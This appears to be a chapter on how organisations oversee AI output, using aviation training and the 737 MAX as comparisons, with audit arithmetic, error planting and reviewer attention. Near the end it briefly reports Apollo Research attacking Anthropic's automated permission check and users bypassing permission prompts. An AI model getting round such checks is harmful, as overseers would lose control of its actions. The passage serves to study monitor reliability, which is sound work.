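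When a manufacturer produces a new variant of an aircraft, pilots of the old one may need differences training. The FAA grades it by how much practice the changes demand:

| Level | Typical training |
|---|---|
| A | Read a bulletin or a revised page of the manual |
| B | Attend a lecture or take a computer course |
| C | Practise one system or task on a training device |
| D | Practise whole manoeuvres in real time on a more realistic device |
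| E | Train in a full flight simulator |

An FAA board sets the minimum training level. It can have pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and then test whether they learned enough. Only differences that need Level E training can lead to a separate type rating.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. A fault in a single sensor could set it off. The MAX had the same type rating as earlier 737s, so pilots who flew those needed only differences training.

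*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing set out to design the plane so that pilots would not need simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably. The FAA approved a Level B course that took about two hours, and Boeing assumed that pilots did not need to know MCAS existed. Yet in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had found the result catastrophic.

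MCAS played a key role in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The committee blames the aircraft's design and the FAA's oversight as well as the training, so better training might not have saved either flight. But knowledge did help the day before the first crash, when MCAS activated repeatedly on the same aircraft and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. They landed safely. The captain reported a problem, but his log entry did not mention cutting the power.

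In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Regulators agreed, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Under the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020), pilots now learn about MCAS in their initial, differences and recurrent training, and practise handling a runaway stabiliser at least once every 36 months. Problems with a new version can also reveal gaps in what people know about the old one. The FAA added training for pilots of the previous generation of 737s, which had similar warning and trim systems.

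### What to do at each release

On the day a model is released, its developer can describe the new features but can't provide a complete list of differences to teach from. The developer finds out which answers have changed only by testing, and can't test everything. The comparison with aviation fails here, because Boeing's engineers knew they had added MCAS and could have told pilots about it.

Aviation's documents can be wrong too. Boeing's manual described an alert that would warn pilots when two sensors disagreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the alert did not work on about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft delivered by November 2018, and Boeing had known of the defect since 2017. Boeing had the right information and failed to pass it on, whereas a model may have regressions that no one knows about.

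Employers could still borrow the idea of matching the training to the size of the change. They would first run the new model on old cases with known answers, then respond to what they find:

| Result on the old cases | Response |
|---|---|
| No new errors in work that overseers accept unchecked | Send a written notice |
| New errors that follow a describable pattern | Teach the pattern, then test people on it |
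| New errors with no clear pattern | Check all work of that kind |
| Too few old cases to tell | Treat the work as newly delegated and audit it |

This scheme is untested. The second response depends on whether people can learn from a description of where the model fails, and there was a benefit on only one of two tasks in the onboarding trials. That is a reason to require overseers to pass a test on unfamiliar cases rather than qualify them for attending the lesson.

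An employer that decides how much retraining its own staff need has an incentive, as Boeing did, to call every update minor. It could reduce the temptation by setting the retraining rules before the release, such as how many new errors would trigger a lesson.

### What a release costs

The lawyer in the earlier example needed about 300 error-free drafts to conclude that no more than 1% contained an error. Suppose a team handles six types of task, and checking a case takes 20 minutes. One audit of a new model then takes

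6 × 300 × 20 minutes = 600 hours,

or 15 person-weeks of 40 hours. If ten reviewers each audited the model separately, they would need 150 person-weeks.

| | One shared audit | Ten separate audits |
|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Person-weeks | 15 | 150 |
| Share of the team's time, with a release every 5 weeks | 30% | 300% |
| Share of the team's time, with a release every 61 weeks | 2.5% | 25% |

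When a new version is released every five weeks, as has happened recently with Gemini Flash, overseers cannot each learn the system's limits separately. Even the shared audit takes almost a third of the team's time, which an employer should weigh against whatever the AI saves.

Sharing also gives each reviewer more errors to learn from. If the new model is wrong on 1% of outputs, the 1,800 cases will contain about 18 errors, which is too many to establish the 1% bound. A reviewer who checks a tenth of the cases will see only about two of those errors and has to learn about the rest from her colleagues' records.

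Those records have to be detailed enough to help someone who wasn't there. In the log entry before the first MAX crash, the crew told engineers that something had gone wrong but not how they had regained control. For an AI error, a useful entry would include the request, the wrong output, the right answer, the model version and how the reviewer noticed the mistake.

#### The case for individual experience

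Reading about a colleague's mistake may not teach as much as making one. Players in the factory game learned by losing money on their own decisions. Reading an error record certainly saves time, but nobody has compared how much people learn from it with how much they learn from their own mistakes.

People who rely on a shared audit also inherit its reviewers' blind spots. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. Two reviewers who each catch 80% will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but having both read every case would double the audit to 30 person-weeks.

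A reasonable compromise is to split the audit among the reviewers and then give everyone a little direct experience. If each reviewer spends four hours learning what the others found and ten hours on 30 test cases with known answers, this adds 3.5 person-weeks for a team of ten. The total is then 18.5 person-weeks, or 37% of the team's time between releases five weeks apart.

The team could save much more by accepting weaker assurance on less important work. Bounding the error rate at 5% takes only 60 error-free cases. If two of the six task types need the 1% bound and the other four need 5%, the audit shrinks from 1,800 cases to 840 and takes seven person-weeks.

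### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who knows the task and the model well can still miss errors because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Part of the explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which is partly reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of odd phrase appears in 80% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. If half of all drafts are faulty, Bayes' rule gives an 89% chance that a draft with such a phrase is faulty. If one draft in 100 is faulty, the chance is only about 7%. When faults are that rare, a reviewer who ignores such phrases will usually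 be right, but she will let through the faulty drafts that show no stronger sign.

As models improve, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if those errors are no subtler than before. This is an inference from studies of people searching pictures, which differs from checking an argument or a program. It fits the two experiments on approving an agent's actions, where people blocked a much larger share of bad actions in the experiment that had more of them. But the tasks differed in so many other ways that the frequency of bad actions may not be the reason.

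#### Planting known errors

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real passengers' bags, then reveals to the screener that the image was a test. Screeners see more targets and get immediate feedback, and their employer learns how many they catch.

A review team could plant known errors among the AI's outputs in the same way. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each output gets through 120 in a 40-hour week. If six of those are tests, they take two hours of her week and raise the share of outputs that contain an error from 1% to about 6%. After five weeks she will have seen 30 tests, enough to reveal a serious problem but not a slight decline. A team of ten will have seen 300, enough to measure an average catch rate of 80% to within about 4.5 percentage points.

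The catch rate also helps the team estimate how many errors it misses:

real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught.

The lawyer found only 20 errors in her new model's drafts. If she had caught 40% of planted errors, she could have estimated that the drafts contained about 50 real ones.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Mistakes saved from an older model may be too easy to spot, so the latest audit is a better source. Planted errors may also make reviewers suspicious of sound outputs, and someone has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. Planted errors are promising given screeners' experience, but their benefit for people who review AI output is untested.

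### How long to work at a stretch

No experiment has established how long someone can review AI output before their attention slips. The testers who reviewed a coding agent's commands caught fewer dangerous ones late in a session, but the early and late results came from different people.

EU aviation-security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes of other work. The same limit might suit an overseer who approves a stream of short commands, but it makes less sense for a lawyer who needs 20 minutes to read one draft and would have to stop after each.

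An employer could plant errors in its own work to measure whether reviewers catch fewer of them late in a session. If the errors appeared at random points in each session, half of the team's 300 tests would come early and half late. A fall in the catch rate from 80% early to 65% late would probably show up within five weeks. Until then, short sessions are a cautious but untested choice.

### What to leave to automated checks

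An oversight team could make time for audits and tests by spending less on routine approvals. An automated check could handle most of an agent's actions, leaving people to review plans, settle disputes and decide high-stakes cases. In the experiment with planted commands, the automated check did far better than the testers. People also seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests, judging by how often they reject each.

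In practice, the alternative to an automated check is often no check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and that 62% of users have used this mode or told Claude Code to stop asking permission for a type of command. If a manager requires manual approval, staff may switch it off.

However, an automated check also makes errors, and the cases it gets wrong can change. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Because even an update that clearly improves a check can introduce new errors, a team that relies on one has to audit updates to the check as well as updates to the model.

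In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation in industrial plants and aircraft takes over the easy parts of a job, so people get less practice and then have to handle the hardest parts. Similarly, reviewers who see only disputes might forget what ordinary good output looks like, and they would never see the errors that the check lets through. Claude Code also hands approval back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session, which is when an unpractised user is most likely to struggle.

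On the other hand, a reviewer who handles only difficult cases sees errors often, which should help keep her alert. The colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on whether people who work with AI lose skill, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on reviewers of AI output. It is therefore untested whether losing routine practice would outweigh the gain in attention.

Airlines have pilots make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days so that they practise before their skills fade. A review team could likewise give everyone a regular share of routine cases. But a random sample of approved actions is a poor way to find dangerous ones. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check stops nine of those ten, a reviewer who looks at a random 500 of the approved actions has only about a 5% chance of seeing the one that got through.

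Routine practice would therefore teach more if it included planted errors. The six tests a week could serve this purpose, especially if the reviewer worked some of them out herself before looking at the AI's answer.
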